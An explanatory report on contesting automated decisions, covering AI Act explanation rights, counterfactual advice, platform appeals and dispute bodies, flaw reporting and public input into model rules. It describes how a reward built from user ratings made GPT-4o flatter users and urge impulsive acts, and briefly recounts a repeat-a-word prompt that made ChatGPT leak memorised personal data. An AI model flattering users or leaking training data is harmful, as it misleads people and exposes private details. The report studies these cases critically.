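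Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, but the Act's text leaves it unclear whether anyone can use it yet. According to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a July 2026 amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify these systems as high-risk. A bank could argue that it owes nobody an explanation until then. An applicant could reply that legislators postponed only certain sections, and Article 86 isn't one of them. The legislators said they postponed those sections because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready (*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*), and a bank can explain a refusal without either.

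In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give applicants specific reasons for refusing credit, such as a high ratio of debt to income. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also lets an applicant dispute errors in her credit file. The credit bureau then has to investigate, but the lender doesn't have to reconsider her application. Stewart (2026) points out in *Beyond Explanation* that the lender's explanation doesn't let her check how the lender calculated the ratio, or test whether correcting a disputed debt would have changed the decision.

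### The cheapest way to a yes

The CJEU suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, such as "you would have got the loan if you had earned £5,000 more". A company can produce one without revealing how its model works. Huang and Grote (2026) say in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that these explanations have become almost the only method for advising people on how to get a better decision next time.

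To produce this advice, a program looks for the cheapest change that would move the applicant's score past the threshold:

minimise c(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ t and x′ ∈ A

Here *x* stands for the applicant's current features, *x′* for the changed ones, and *c* for how hard it is to get from one to the other. The model's score is *f*, the threshold is *t*, and *A* is the set of changes she could make.

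Suppose a bank gives applicants one point for every £1,000 of income and three for every year in their current job, and takes off two for every £1,000 of card debt. It lends to anyone who scores at least 40. An applicant earns £30,000, has been in her job for four years and owes £6,000 on her cards, so she scores 30 + 12 − 12 = 30. She judges each possible change by how long it would take, and reckons she would need three months to raise her income by £1,000 and two months to pay off £1,000 of debt.

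| Feature | Change worth 10 points | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | £10,000 more | 30 months |
| Card debt | £5,000 less | 10 months |
| Time in current job | 3 years and 4 months more | 40 months |

When both the score and the time required are linear, as here, the fastest option is to change whichever feature adds the most points per month. The bank should therefore advise her to pay off £5,000.

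This calculation treats the features as independent, but they rarely are. While she pays off her debt, she also spends longer in her job. After eight months she would have paid off £4,000, worth eight points, and gained two more points for the extra time in her job, so she could apply two months earlier than the table suggests. Huang and Grote describe a proposal by Karimi and colleagues to base such advice on a causal model, which would include these knock-on effects. The bank would still have to guess how hard each change would be for her, since it doesn't know whether she could easily get overtime or has a sick parent to support.

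### When following the advice fails

Suppose she follows the eight-month plan and reaches exactly 40 points. If the bank has raised its threshold to 43 in the meantime because more borrowers are defaulting, it will refuse her again. Advice that asks for the smallest change is especially vulnerable to a rise in the threshold because it takes her only just past the old one. The bank could recommend a bigger change, which would take her longer, or promise to judge her by the old model for a year, which would mean accepting some borrowers it now considers too risky.

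Some explanations give advice that people can't follow. Huang and Grote give the example of telling a rejected job applicant that she would have got an interview if she were three years younger. The program can exclude features that people can't change, but then it may hide an unlawful reason for rejecting her. The features that help people contest a decision, such as age, race and sex, are mostly ones they can't change, so a single counterfactual is unlikely to help someone both contest a decision and learn what to change to get a different one.

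Advice can also get someone a loan without making her any more likely to repay it. The applicant could borrow £5,000 from her brother to pay off her cards. Her score would rise to 40, but she would owe as much as before. Suppose 15% of borrowers with her level of debt default, compared with 5% of those with little debt. If 100 applicants did the same, the bank might expect five defaults and get fifteen. The people who defaulted could end up worse off than if the bank had refused them. Once the bank noticed, it would probably change the model, and its earlier advice would then be out of date for people who really had paid off their debts.

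### Finding grounds to contest

Advice on how to do better next time assumes the refusal was correct. If the bank has recorded £6,000 of debt but the applicant owes only £1,000, she should already have scored 40, and she can't pay off £5,000 she doesn't owe. She needs to see the figure the bank recorded. The CJEU noted that the GDPR lets people see this, but through their general right to see their data rather than the right to an explanation.

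Discrimination is harder to prove. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder who was at the centre of a discrimination case over personality tests for low-skilled service jobs. The case depended on the counterfactual that he would have got an interview if he had done better on the test. But he would also need to show that his illness had caused the poor result and didn't affect his work, and he could not learn either of these things from the model.

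Testing one characteristic at a time can miss discrimination. An applicant might find that she would still have been refused an interview if she were white or if she were a man, but would have got one if she were a white man. Testing every combination of changes takes seven tests for three yes-or-no characteristics and 1,023 for ten. An employer that chooses which results to disclose can leave out the one that reveals discrimination.

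Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model. Stewart's more detailed proposal would let a rejected applicant make up to 50 queries to the version of the model that assessed her. In Stewart's hypothetical example, a hiring tool scores a 58-year-old woman 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference, but wouldn't automatically have to reverse its decision.

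This would give her much better evidence than a reason the employer picked. The main danger is that a company could make the test version behave better than the real one, as some carmakers did with emissions tests. Stewart suggests unannounced checks by regulators and penalties for companies that rig the test version.

### Do people with reasons win more often?

There seems to be no published experiment in which some people get reasons for a real automated decision, others don't, and researchers compare how often each group appeals, how often it wins and how many of the final decisions are right. The closest evidence comes from legal disputes. Stewart collected 168 cases about algorithmic decisions, dating from 2012 to 2025 and covering 19 countries, and recorded how well the organisation had explained itself and whether challengers got evidence about how the system behaved. Stewart counted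 a challenge as successful if it led to a court victory, a regulator's finding against the organisation or a settlement of at least $50,000.

| Organisation's explanation | Success with evidence | Success without evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 34 of 36 | 0 of 4 |
| Partial | 34 of 37 | 1 of 5 |
| None | 33 of 35 | 0 of 4 |

Challenges succeeded far more often when people had evidence, but no more often when they had an explanation. Stewart says this pattern "almost certainly reflects selection effects" and doesn't show that evidence caused the successes. Lawyers turn away people who can't prove their case, and people who accept an explanation never sue. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether an explanation helps someone decide to challenge a decision, or settle the matter before it reaches a lawyer.

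The way Stewart classified the cases is also a problem. In borderline cases, Stewart counted people who could make specific, testable claims about the system as having some evidence, and people who made only general claims as having none. Those with specific claims were probably more likely to win anyway.

One person classified all the cases, and at least one classification looks wrong. Stewart attributes the failure of *Twitter v. Taamneh* to Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what users post, but the Supreme Court decided that case on other grounds. The study still makes it plausible that a good explanation without evidence is of little use in court, though only four cases had exactly that combination.

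A proper experiment would have to measure more than the number of appeals, because explanations could raise or lower that number. In the workshops for *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), participants said they needed an explanation to appeal, but also that an explanation might show them there was no reason to.

Suppose a lender rejects 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. If the lender gives no reasons, 100 applicants appeal roughly at random, including ten who were wrongly rejected. If the lender gives reasons, only 60 appeal, but 30 of them were wrongly rejected. Provided the reviewers get every case right, giving reasons cuts appeals by 40% and triples the number of corrected mistakes. To detect this, researchers would have to check a sample of the rejections that nobody appealed, as well as the appeals.

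Several studies have instead measured whether people feel fairly treated, which is easier. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage*, ran three experiments on how just people considered automated decisions when the style of explanation varied, and concluded that there may be no best style. *AppealMod* (2023) describes an online experiment in which the design of the appeal process made no difference to how fair participants thought it was, but their appeals were hypothetical and could not change the outcome. These studies don't show whether explanations lead to more accurate decisions, since people can feel fairly treated by a lender that has made a mistake.

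Reasons also won't help people who don't know how to appeal. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes Myers West's survey of social media users whose content had been removed. Of those who answered, 230 had appealed and 245 had not. Some of the 245 said they didn't know how to appeal or didn't expect a reply. The survey didn't compare people who had received reasons with people who hadn't.

### Reasons when nothing changes

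On one view, an explanation matters mainly because it helps a person seek a review. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of policy submissions, describes the steps involved. A person has to learn that somebody made a decision about her and that she can contest it, understand it well enough to judge whether she should, and reach someone who can review it. An explanation helps only with understanding the decision. If a bank refuses her a loan and there is no reviewer, or the reviewer has no power to change the decision, she can't get it reversed even if she knows the reason for it.

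It seems reasonable to hold a model to a higher standard of explanation than a human loan officer, because a model can repeat the same mistake thousands of times, while one officer's prejudice affects only the people he sees. Some critics of a right to explanation object to this higher standard, since the officer may not be able to say exactly why he distrusted an applicant either. Their objection is a fair reason not to demand perfect explanations.

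Others think that reasons have value even when the decision stands. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) draws on research on responses to authority, which found that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when they get reasons they can understand. Some workshop participants in *A cold, technical decision-maker* also saw an explanation as a sign of respect.

Greater acceptance is welcome when the decision is right, but a soothing explanation may stop someone from appealing a wrong one, and the organisation can then leave its mistake uncorrected. Abiri wants people to get a credible review of the decision as well as reasons for it.

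A better argument for giving reasons without offering a review is that reasons help people plan. Suppose a self-employed builder learns that a bank never lends to anyone with less than two years of accounts. He can stop applying there, try a lender with different rules or wait until he has two years of accounts. The bank hasn't changed its decision or its model, but he is better off for knowing the reason, provided it is the real one.

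## What do complaints and appeals change?

Much of the evidence on what happens when people can appeal comes from social media, where AI systems remove posts and suspend accounts in huge numbers.

### How many mistakes do appeals correct?

Suppose a platform's automated filter removes a million posts in a month, 100,000 of them by mistake. Half of the people who wrongly lost a post notice that it has gone. Half of those find the appeal form, and a fifth of those who find it fill it in. Reviewers look at all these appeals and restore 90% of the posts. The share of the filter's mistakes that appeals correct is therefore:

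0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.045, or 4.5%

That means 5,000 appeals and 4,500 restored posts, while 95,500 other posts stay down. Another 1,000 people appeal although their posts did break the rules, and they all lose. The platform can then truthfully announce that it reversed 75% of appealed decisions (4,500 of 6,000).

This reversal rate shows that the reviewers are willing to overrule the filter. It also shows that the filter makes mistakes, but not how many. A platform with a much better filter could publish the same rate:

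| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Posts removed by mistake | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Appeals | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Posts restored | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Reversal rate | 75% | 75% |
| Share of mistakes corrected | 4.5% | 45% |

Someone could tell the two platforms apart by checking a random sample of 1,000 removals from each, including removals that nobody appealed. About 100 would be mistakes at Platform A and about 10 at Platform B.

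Platform A could also help far more people by using the appeals to repair its filter. If its engineers traced the reversals to a fault that caused a fifth of the mistakes, fixing it would prevent 20,000 wrongful removals a month, more than four times as many as the appeals correct.

Meta missed such a chance with a cartoon about police violence in Colombia. The company keeps "banks" of images that its reviewers have judged to break the rules, and its software automatically removes new copies. A reviewer had added the cartoon by mistake. Of the 215 people who appealed, 98% won, but their successful appeals did not lead Meta to take the cartoon out of the bank, so the software kept removing it. Meta took it out only after a user brought the case to the Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*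 reports that Meta has since introduced a system to spot such errors in the banks sooner.

### Internal appeals in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act lets users appeal moderation decisions to the platform itself first. In the Act's first two years, users appealed 165 million decisions and platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Hardly any other complaint system has corrected that many decisions. But platforms make billions of moderation decisions a year, and the 30% reversal rate doesn't show how many of the unappealed decisions were wrong.

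Meta has published an estimate that does include them. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content produced on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter. That is a percentage of the hundreds of billions of items people posted, not of what Meta removed. If people posted 200 billion items, 0.1% would be 200 million mistakes, and even a tenth of that would be 20 million.

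People who want content taken down have had less success. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026), a question to the Commission from a member of the European Parliament, cites tests by HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse. When platforms refused to act on HateAid's reports, 24% of its internal complaints succeeded in 2024 but only 7.2% in 2025. After HateAid had used every available remedy, platforms had removed 57% of the illegal content it reported. HateAid chose what to report, so its later cases may have been harder, but platforms should explain a fall of more than two-thirds.

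A complaint can also fail before anyone reads it, as most of the Comptroller's test calls did in New York. The Commission found that reporting illegal content on Facebook and Instagram took 11 to 20 clicks. On 30 November 2026, the Commission accepted Meta's promise to cut this to two within four months (Stanciuc, *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*, 2026). The promise is legally binding, and Meta will also drop messages suggesting that users consult a lawyer before they report anything (The Brussels Times, *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures*, 2026). People who appeal a removal will get a text box and be able to attach up to three files.

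These changes should get more complaints to a reviewer, and the extra context may help the reviewer decide correctly. They don't require Meta to trace mistakes back to its moderation systems. They also don't solve the problem of unjustified account suspensions, as Ströbele Romero (2026) points out in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* ("Meta makes superficial improvements").

### Winning by default

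A user who loses the internal appeal, or skips it, can go to an out-of-court dispute body. Nine organisations are officially certified to do this work. Users generally pay nothing, and the platform pays a fee. The platform must engage in good faith but doesn't have to follow the body's decisions.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers one of these bodies from April 2025 to March 2026. It received more than 24,000 disputes about six platforms, and 12,400 were eligible. By the end of March it had decided about 10,300:

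| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed the content and disagreed with the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
| Reviewed the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
| Found for the user by default, because the platform had not supplied the content | 7,378 | 72% |

When the centre could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Including default decisions, users won 88% of cases, but in most of those no independent reviewer had looked at the post or account.

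The 59% is also not the platforms' error rate, because campaign groups that know the rules well submitted more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases and presumably picked posts they expected to win on. In 84% of the reviewed cases from digiQ, a Slovak group, the centre found that a platform had left up hate speech that broke its own rules. Most of these posts were in Slovak and had either got past the automated filters or never been assessed. This is good evidence of a weakness in moderating Slovak, though it can't show how common such posts are.

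The process works worst for account suspensions. Users sent the centre more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them, but platforms supplied the content in fewer than 150 cases. Sometimes they said they couldn't find it. The centre sided with the user in 35% of the suspensions it could review. If the same share applied to all 5,000, about 1,750 people would have wrongly lost their accounts, but carrying out every default decision would also restore about 3,250 accounts that platforms had been right to suspend. Platforms therefore have a defensible reason not to follow default decisions, though they could avoid most of these decisions by sending the content.

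### Do platforms carry out the decisions?

In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report figures from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. In 64.9% of its cases, the platform ended up handling the content as User Rights thought it should. The figure was close to 90% for TikTok and about 13% for Meta.

However, this measure includes cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, which left nothing to carry out, and cases the platform settled by reversing its decision at the start. A second measure is how often the person complaining got what they wanted, which was 69% of the time at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and less than 7% at Meta. Everyone who wrote the article works for either User Rights or a company that sells moderation software, so they all have reasons to want platforms to take disputes more seriously. But they would have had little reason to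 invent such a large gap between TikTok and Meta.

Appeals Centre Europe can't give a comparable rate because platforms don't consistently tell it what they did with its decisions. Eunseo Hong reported for Courthouse News that Meta had carried out about 100 of the centre's reversals by August 2025. The centre has sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three campaign groups, including digiQ, and knows of only a handful that platforms followed. In March 2026 it received hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram after a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray. When it published its report, it had reviewed 20 of the comments and found that all broke Meta's rules, but several were still online.

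Platforms must publish the share of these decisions that they implement, so regulators can compare these figures with the dispute bodies'. The Act also lists following the decisions as one way for a large platform to reduce systemic risks. Although no single decision is binding, this gives the Commission some grounds to question a platform that ignores nearly all of them.

### Meta's Oversight Board

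The Oversight Board has more power over individual posts than over Meta's rules and systems. Meta must carry out the Board's rulings on posts unless doing so could break the law. It can refuse the Board's recommendations on rules and systems, but must reply to them publicly within 60 days. In September 2026, the Board ordered Meta to remove two deepfakes, one of a Scottish councillor and one of a Muslim campaigner, and made nine recommendations (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*).

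The Oversight Board says Meta has honoured its rulings, but the Board issues very few. In 2024 people submitted 558,235 appeals and the Board issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Of the 65, 31 were summary decisions, which the Board issues when Meta changes its mind after learning that the Board has selected the case. The Board therefore could have overruled Meta in at most 34 decisions, although the prospect of a ruling probably helped to change Meta's mind in the other 31.

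The recommendations can affect far more people than a ruling on a single post. After one recommendation, Meta began letting users avoid a penalty for a first minor violation by completing a short lesson about the rule. Nearly three million people started the lesson in three months, and more than 80% finished it.

The Board tracks what happens to its recommendations and counts one as implemented only if published information demonstrates it. In August 2025 the position was as follows:

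| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Implemented, with published evidence | 60 |
| Partly implemented, with published evidence | 47 |
| Meta reports progress | 89 |
| Meta says it has done this or already did it, without published evidence | 47 |
| Declined | 46 |
| Omitted or reframed by Meta | 26 |

Meta had demonstrably carried out 19% of the recommendations in full and another 15% in part. The Board's headline figure of 74% also includes work in progress and work that Meta says it already does. In its five-year report, the Board says Meta "has implemented 75%" of the recommendations, but the report's own table doesn't support that claim.

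By Meta's separate count, it had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025 (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). An appendix gives updates on 89 of them and labels 21 "complete", but this can simply mean that Meta has stopped working on them. One of the 21 concerned researchers who lost access to CrowdTangle, a tool for studying posts, when Meta shut it down. The Board wanted Meta to give them access to the tool's replacement within three weeks of applying. As proof, it asked for a list of the researchers and how long each had waited. Meta refused to share the list, citing privacy, and marked the recommendation complete, although it could have reported the waiting times without the names.

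Even a recommendation that Meta has demonstrably carried out may not have had the effect the Board reports. After Meta relaxed its restrictions on the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", the Board found a 19.5% increase in daily posts that used the word and had over 50,000 views. The Board compared March–August 2024 with October 2024–April 2025. Israel killed the leaders of Hezbollah and Hamas around the start of the second period, so people would probably have used the word more often anyway.

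Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) reported that Meta funds the Board through a trust and has committed money through 2028. The trust makes it hard for Meta to punish an unwelcome ruling, but both organisations benefit if the Board looks influential. Abiri argues that a credible review should be able to fix "both outcomes and rules". The Board can compel Meta to fix an outcome, but it can only try to persuade Meta to change the rules.

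### Do YouTube's buttons work?

Pressing a "not interested" button is a much simpler kind of complaint. In 2022 Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky of the Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit, tested YouTube's buttons in *Does This Button Work?*. Nearly 23,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "stop recommending" button to videos and randomly assigned each volunteer to a group. Pressing the button sent YouTube a different kind of feedback in each of four groups, and nothing in a control group.

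The researchers then measured how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones. Because the volunteers had received more than 500 million recommendations, the researchers had people judge the similarity of a sample of video pairs and trained a model to estimate it for the rest.

| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
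| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

For every 100 unwanted videos YouTube would otherwise have recommended, volunteers who used "dislike" still got 88. YouTube replied that its controls deliberately don't block whole topics or viewpoints, because this could create echo chambers. That is a fair reason not to block a topic when someone dislikes one news report, but a weaker one when someone keeps rejecting videos of car crashes.

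A later test had a very different result. For *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024), Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick created automated accounts that watched many videos on one topic and then tried to stop YouTube from recommending it. Pressing "not interested" removed 88% of the topic's recommendations from the home page, on average, and worked better than any other method they tested. It had little effect on the recommendations beside a video that was playing.

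YouTube may have improved the button in the meantime, but the tests also differed. The automated accounts pressed it repeatedly and gave YouTube no conflicting signals, whereas Mozilla's volunteers watched as usual. The button may therefore work well for someone persistent and poorly for most other people. In a survey of 300 American users for the later study, 44% didn't know it existed. Neither study measured whether pressing a button changes what YouTube shows anyone else.

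### Reporting flaws and incidents

Someone who discovers a dangerous flaw in a chatbot can report it to the company, even though she may have no decision to appeal. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues found that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, eventually printed passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing, as security researchers often do. ChatGPT later started refusing such requests. But Nasr and colleagues had warned that blocking one prompt is much easier than fixing the underlying problem, which was that the model had memorised the text.

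Shayne Longpre and colleagues argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that AI companies handle reports of flaws less well than the software industry handles security bugs. They propose a standard report form, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a central body to pass reports on to every affected developer. The central body would be particularly useful because a trick that works on one model often works on others. These reforms would help a report reach the right engineers, but they wouldn't oblige anyone to fix the flaw. A report to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI has caused or nearly caused harm, doesn't oblige anyone to fix the flaw either.

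California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering them. Members of the public can also report incidents. The office must review the developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's, and the law doesn't require it to order a fix.

The EU's AI Act contains a stronger duty. After a serious incident involving a high-risk system, the company that provides the system must report it, investigate and take corrective action, and the national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of being notified. These requirements will probably have little effect before December 2027, when the postponed rules on which systems count as high-risk begin to apply. Anyone who thinks a company has broken the Act can also complain to the national authority. The authority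 must consider the complaint in its monitoring, but the seven-day deadline applies only when the company itself reports an incident.

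## Can user ratings and public consultations change a model?

User ratings can change a chatbot without anyone at the company deciding that the users were right. The company can feed millions of thumbs-up ratings into training, which alters the model for everyone. A researcher who reports a flaw, by contrast, needs someone at the company to read the report and agree with it. In a public consultation, people say deliberately how a model should behave, but their answers have no effect until someone with authority adopts them.

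### How ratings become a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its chatbots through reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, each response gets a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward combines several signals, such as whether the response is correct, safe and liked by users. Since nobody has rated the new responses, companies typically train a second model on past ratings to predict how users would rate them.

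Suppose a reward *R* has only two terms:

R = m + w × u

Here *m* is the main score, which covers accuracy and safety, *u* is the predicted user rating, and *w* is the weight the company gives to ratings. For example, a user asks about her plan to put all her savings into a friend's restaurant. One response warns her that she would have no money left for emergencies, while the other calls the plan bold and inspiring.

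| Response | Main score | Predicted rating | Reward if w = 0.2 | Reward if w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.80 | 0.50 | **0.90** | 0.95 |
| Flattering | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.88 | **0.97** |

The flattering response scores higher than the accurate one once the weight exceeds (0.80 − 0.70) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.25. Users' tastes are the same in both columns, and the accurate answer still has the higher main score. The final gap is only 0.02, but training repeats such comparisons over a huge number of prompts, so the model can learn to flatter in general.

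The same thing can happen even if the weight on ratings doesn't increase. If engineers add other signals and reduce the weight on the main score from 1 to 0.7, while *w* stays at 0.2, the accurate response gets 0.66 and the flattering one 0.67.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or eager to please. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

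OpenAI's update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI did not publish the weights or a comparison with a model trained without the ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused.

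Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the pre-launch tests specifically measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI launched the model because of the users' positive reaction, and later said this was the wrong decision. Users' approval had influenced both the training and the decision to launch, so the user trial was a poor check on a model that had learned to win approval.

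OpenAI then spent two days watching how people used the update. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded, partly from user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. User feedback therefore contributed to both the mistake and its correction. The ratings had pushed the model towards flattery automatically during training, whereas after the launch staff had to interpret the feedback and had the authority to withdraw the update.

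OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block launches over behavioural problems even when the metrics looked good. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should reduce flattery only if users eventually tire of it.

### Users get GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, noted that users got no transition period. Many users were upset. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quoted a Reddit post, with 10,000 upvotes, by someone who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring the model back for subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users had it again. VentureBeat reported that he also promised "plenty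 of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as creative work to a newer one. Business customers could keep using GPT-4o in their customised chatbots until 3 April.

OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). If that is a share of all users, it understates the model's popularity among those who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. For a service with 500 million daily users, 0.1% would be half a million people.

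The protest changed the model's deployment for about six months. It may also have influenced later models, since OpenAI wrote in its release notes that the tone of GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback", though it didn't specify which feedback. The Decoder describes GPT-4o as known for its people-pleasing style, so some of the protesters may have wanted back a milder form of the trait that OpenAI had tried to remove in April. Giving users what they ask for can conflict with protecting them from flattery, and OpenAI didn't have to answer to any outside body on either.

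### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written statement of how they should behave. In its original method, a grading model picked whichever of two responses better fitted a given principle, and these choices shaped the reward. Changing the principles would therefore change the model, and people could read the principles, unlike the weights in a reward.

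In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, let members of the public write a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, who already knew something about generative AI. Participants proposed 1,127 rules and cast 38,252 votes on them. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything they considered hateful, irrelevant or unworkable, which left 275 rules.

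Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. The researchers then scored each rule by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it:

consensus = (share of group A agreeing) × (share of group B agreeing)

The final set was made up of the highest-scoring rules, added until it contained 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. In practice, a rule needed a score of about 0.72. Suppose group A has 800 members and group B has 200, and 95% of A but 50% of B support a rule. The rule has 86% support overall but scores 0.475 (0.95 × 0.5), so it fails.

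*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this process a kind of majority rule. That is only partly right. A large group can't outvote a smaller one, but a minority too small or scattered to form its own group has no such protection. The process also leaves out rules on which the groups disagree. The finished constitution omits both a proposed rule that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare, but a chatbot still has to answer questions on which individual and collective interests conflict.

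About half of the public's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's, but the public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. To measure the effect, the researchers trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The two did about equally well on language and maths, but the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, such as age, religion and disability. It also explained why the moon landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

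The researchers had no direct way to measure whether a model followed its constitution. In a blog post with the same title, Anthropic described the difference in bias as small and said that using the same training prompts for both models was probably a mistake, since some of the public's rules may have had little to do with those prompts. The public's model matched the opinions of US political groups less well than the other model did, by two or three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, which would fit the public's wish for impartiality.

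That was an experiment, but Anthropic also drew on the consultation for the models it released in March 2024. It kept most of its existing principles and added one from the consultation, about understanding and accommodating people with disabilities. *The Claude 3 Model Family* credits the public process for the addition and says that the new principle reduced stereotype bias. This is a rare case of a change to a commercial model that can be traced to a public consultation, though Anthropic chose which idea to adopt.

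In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains why it wants the behaviour it describes. The company said it had asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments, and did not mention a public vote.

### OpenAI's survey of a thousand people

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reported on a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English and a third of whom were in the United States. Without reading the Model Spec, each person ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen, and explained the rankings.

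An AI model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. This figure probably counts pairs of responses, in which case random rankings would agree 50% of the time, so 80% is less impressive than it sounds. The AI model had also learned from human preferences in earlier training, which may have brought its rankings closer to people's than the Model Spec alone would have.

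OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In one, an AI model drafted new wording and kept the versions that brought the AI's rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and an AI model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed a request that the automated method had missed: people wanted the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI didn't show participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether participants would have recognised the proposals as their own.

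The proposals then went through OpenAI's internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary, reproduces one adopted change, which is mostly a clarification. The old text allowed "general" persuasive political content, and the new text allows it if it is for a broad audience, whichever politician or party it concerns. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not adopt two requests for more substantial changes, both of which had considerable support. It refused to allow political content tailored to particular people, because of the risk of mass manipulation, and put off allowing erotica for adults until it had done more research.

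The survey changed a rule, but OpenAI has not reported measuring whether the new wording changed any model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the Spec usually describes behaviour the company expects to achieve within three months, and that its models don't yet fully follow it. OpenAI has published tests of how closely its models follow the Spec, so it could run the relevant ones on models from before and after the change. The company also says that public feedback has led to many changes in the Spec, but that its own staff approve the final text.

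### Agents that deliberate for people

Few people have time to debate AI policy, and researchers at Google DeepMind have tested whether AI agents could do it for them. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had 746 people help divide a budget among AI safety priorities in three ways. They joined a group discussion themselves, sent an agent that had interviewed them to take part for them, or gave their views to a single AI that made the decision. In the first two cases, the other participants were AI agents playing invented people.

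Most participants preferred to take part in the discussion themselves, but they liked sending an agent better than leaving the decision to a single AI. Sending an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion.

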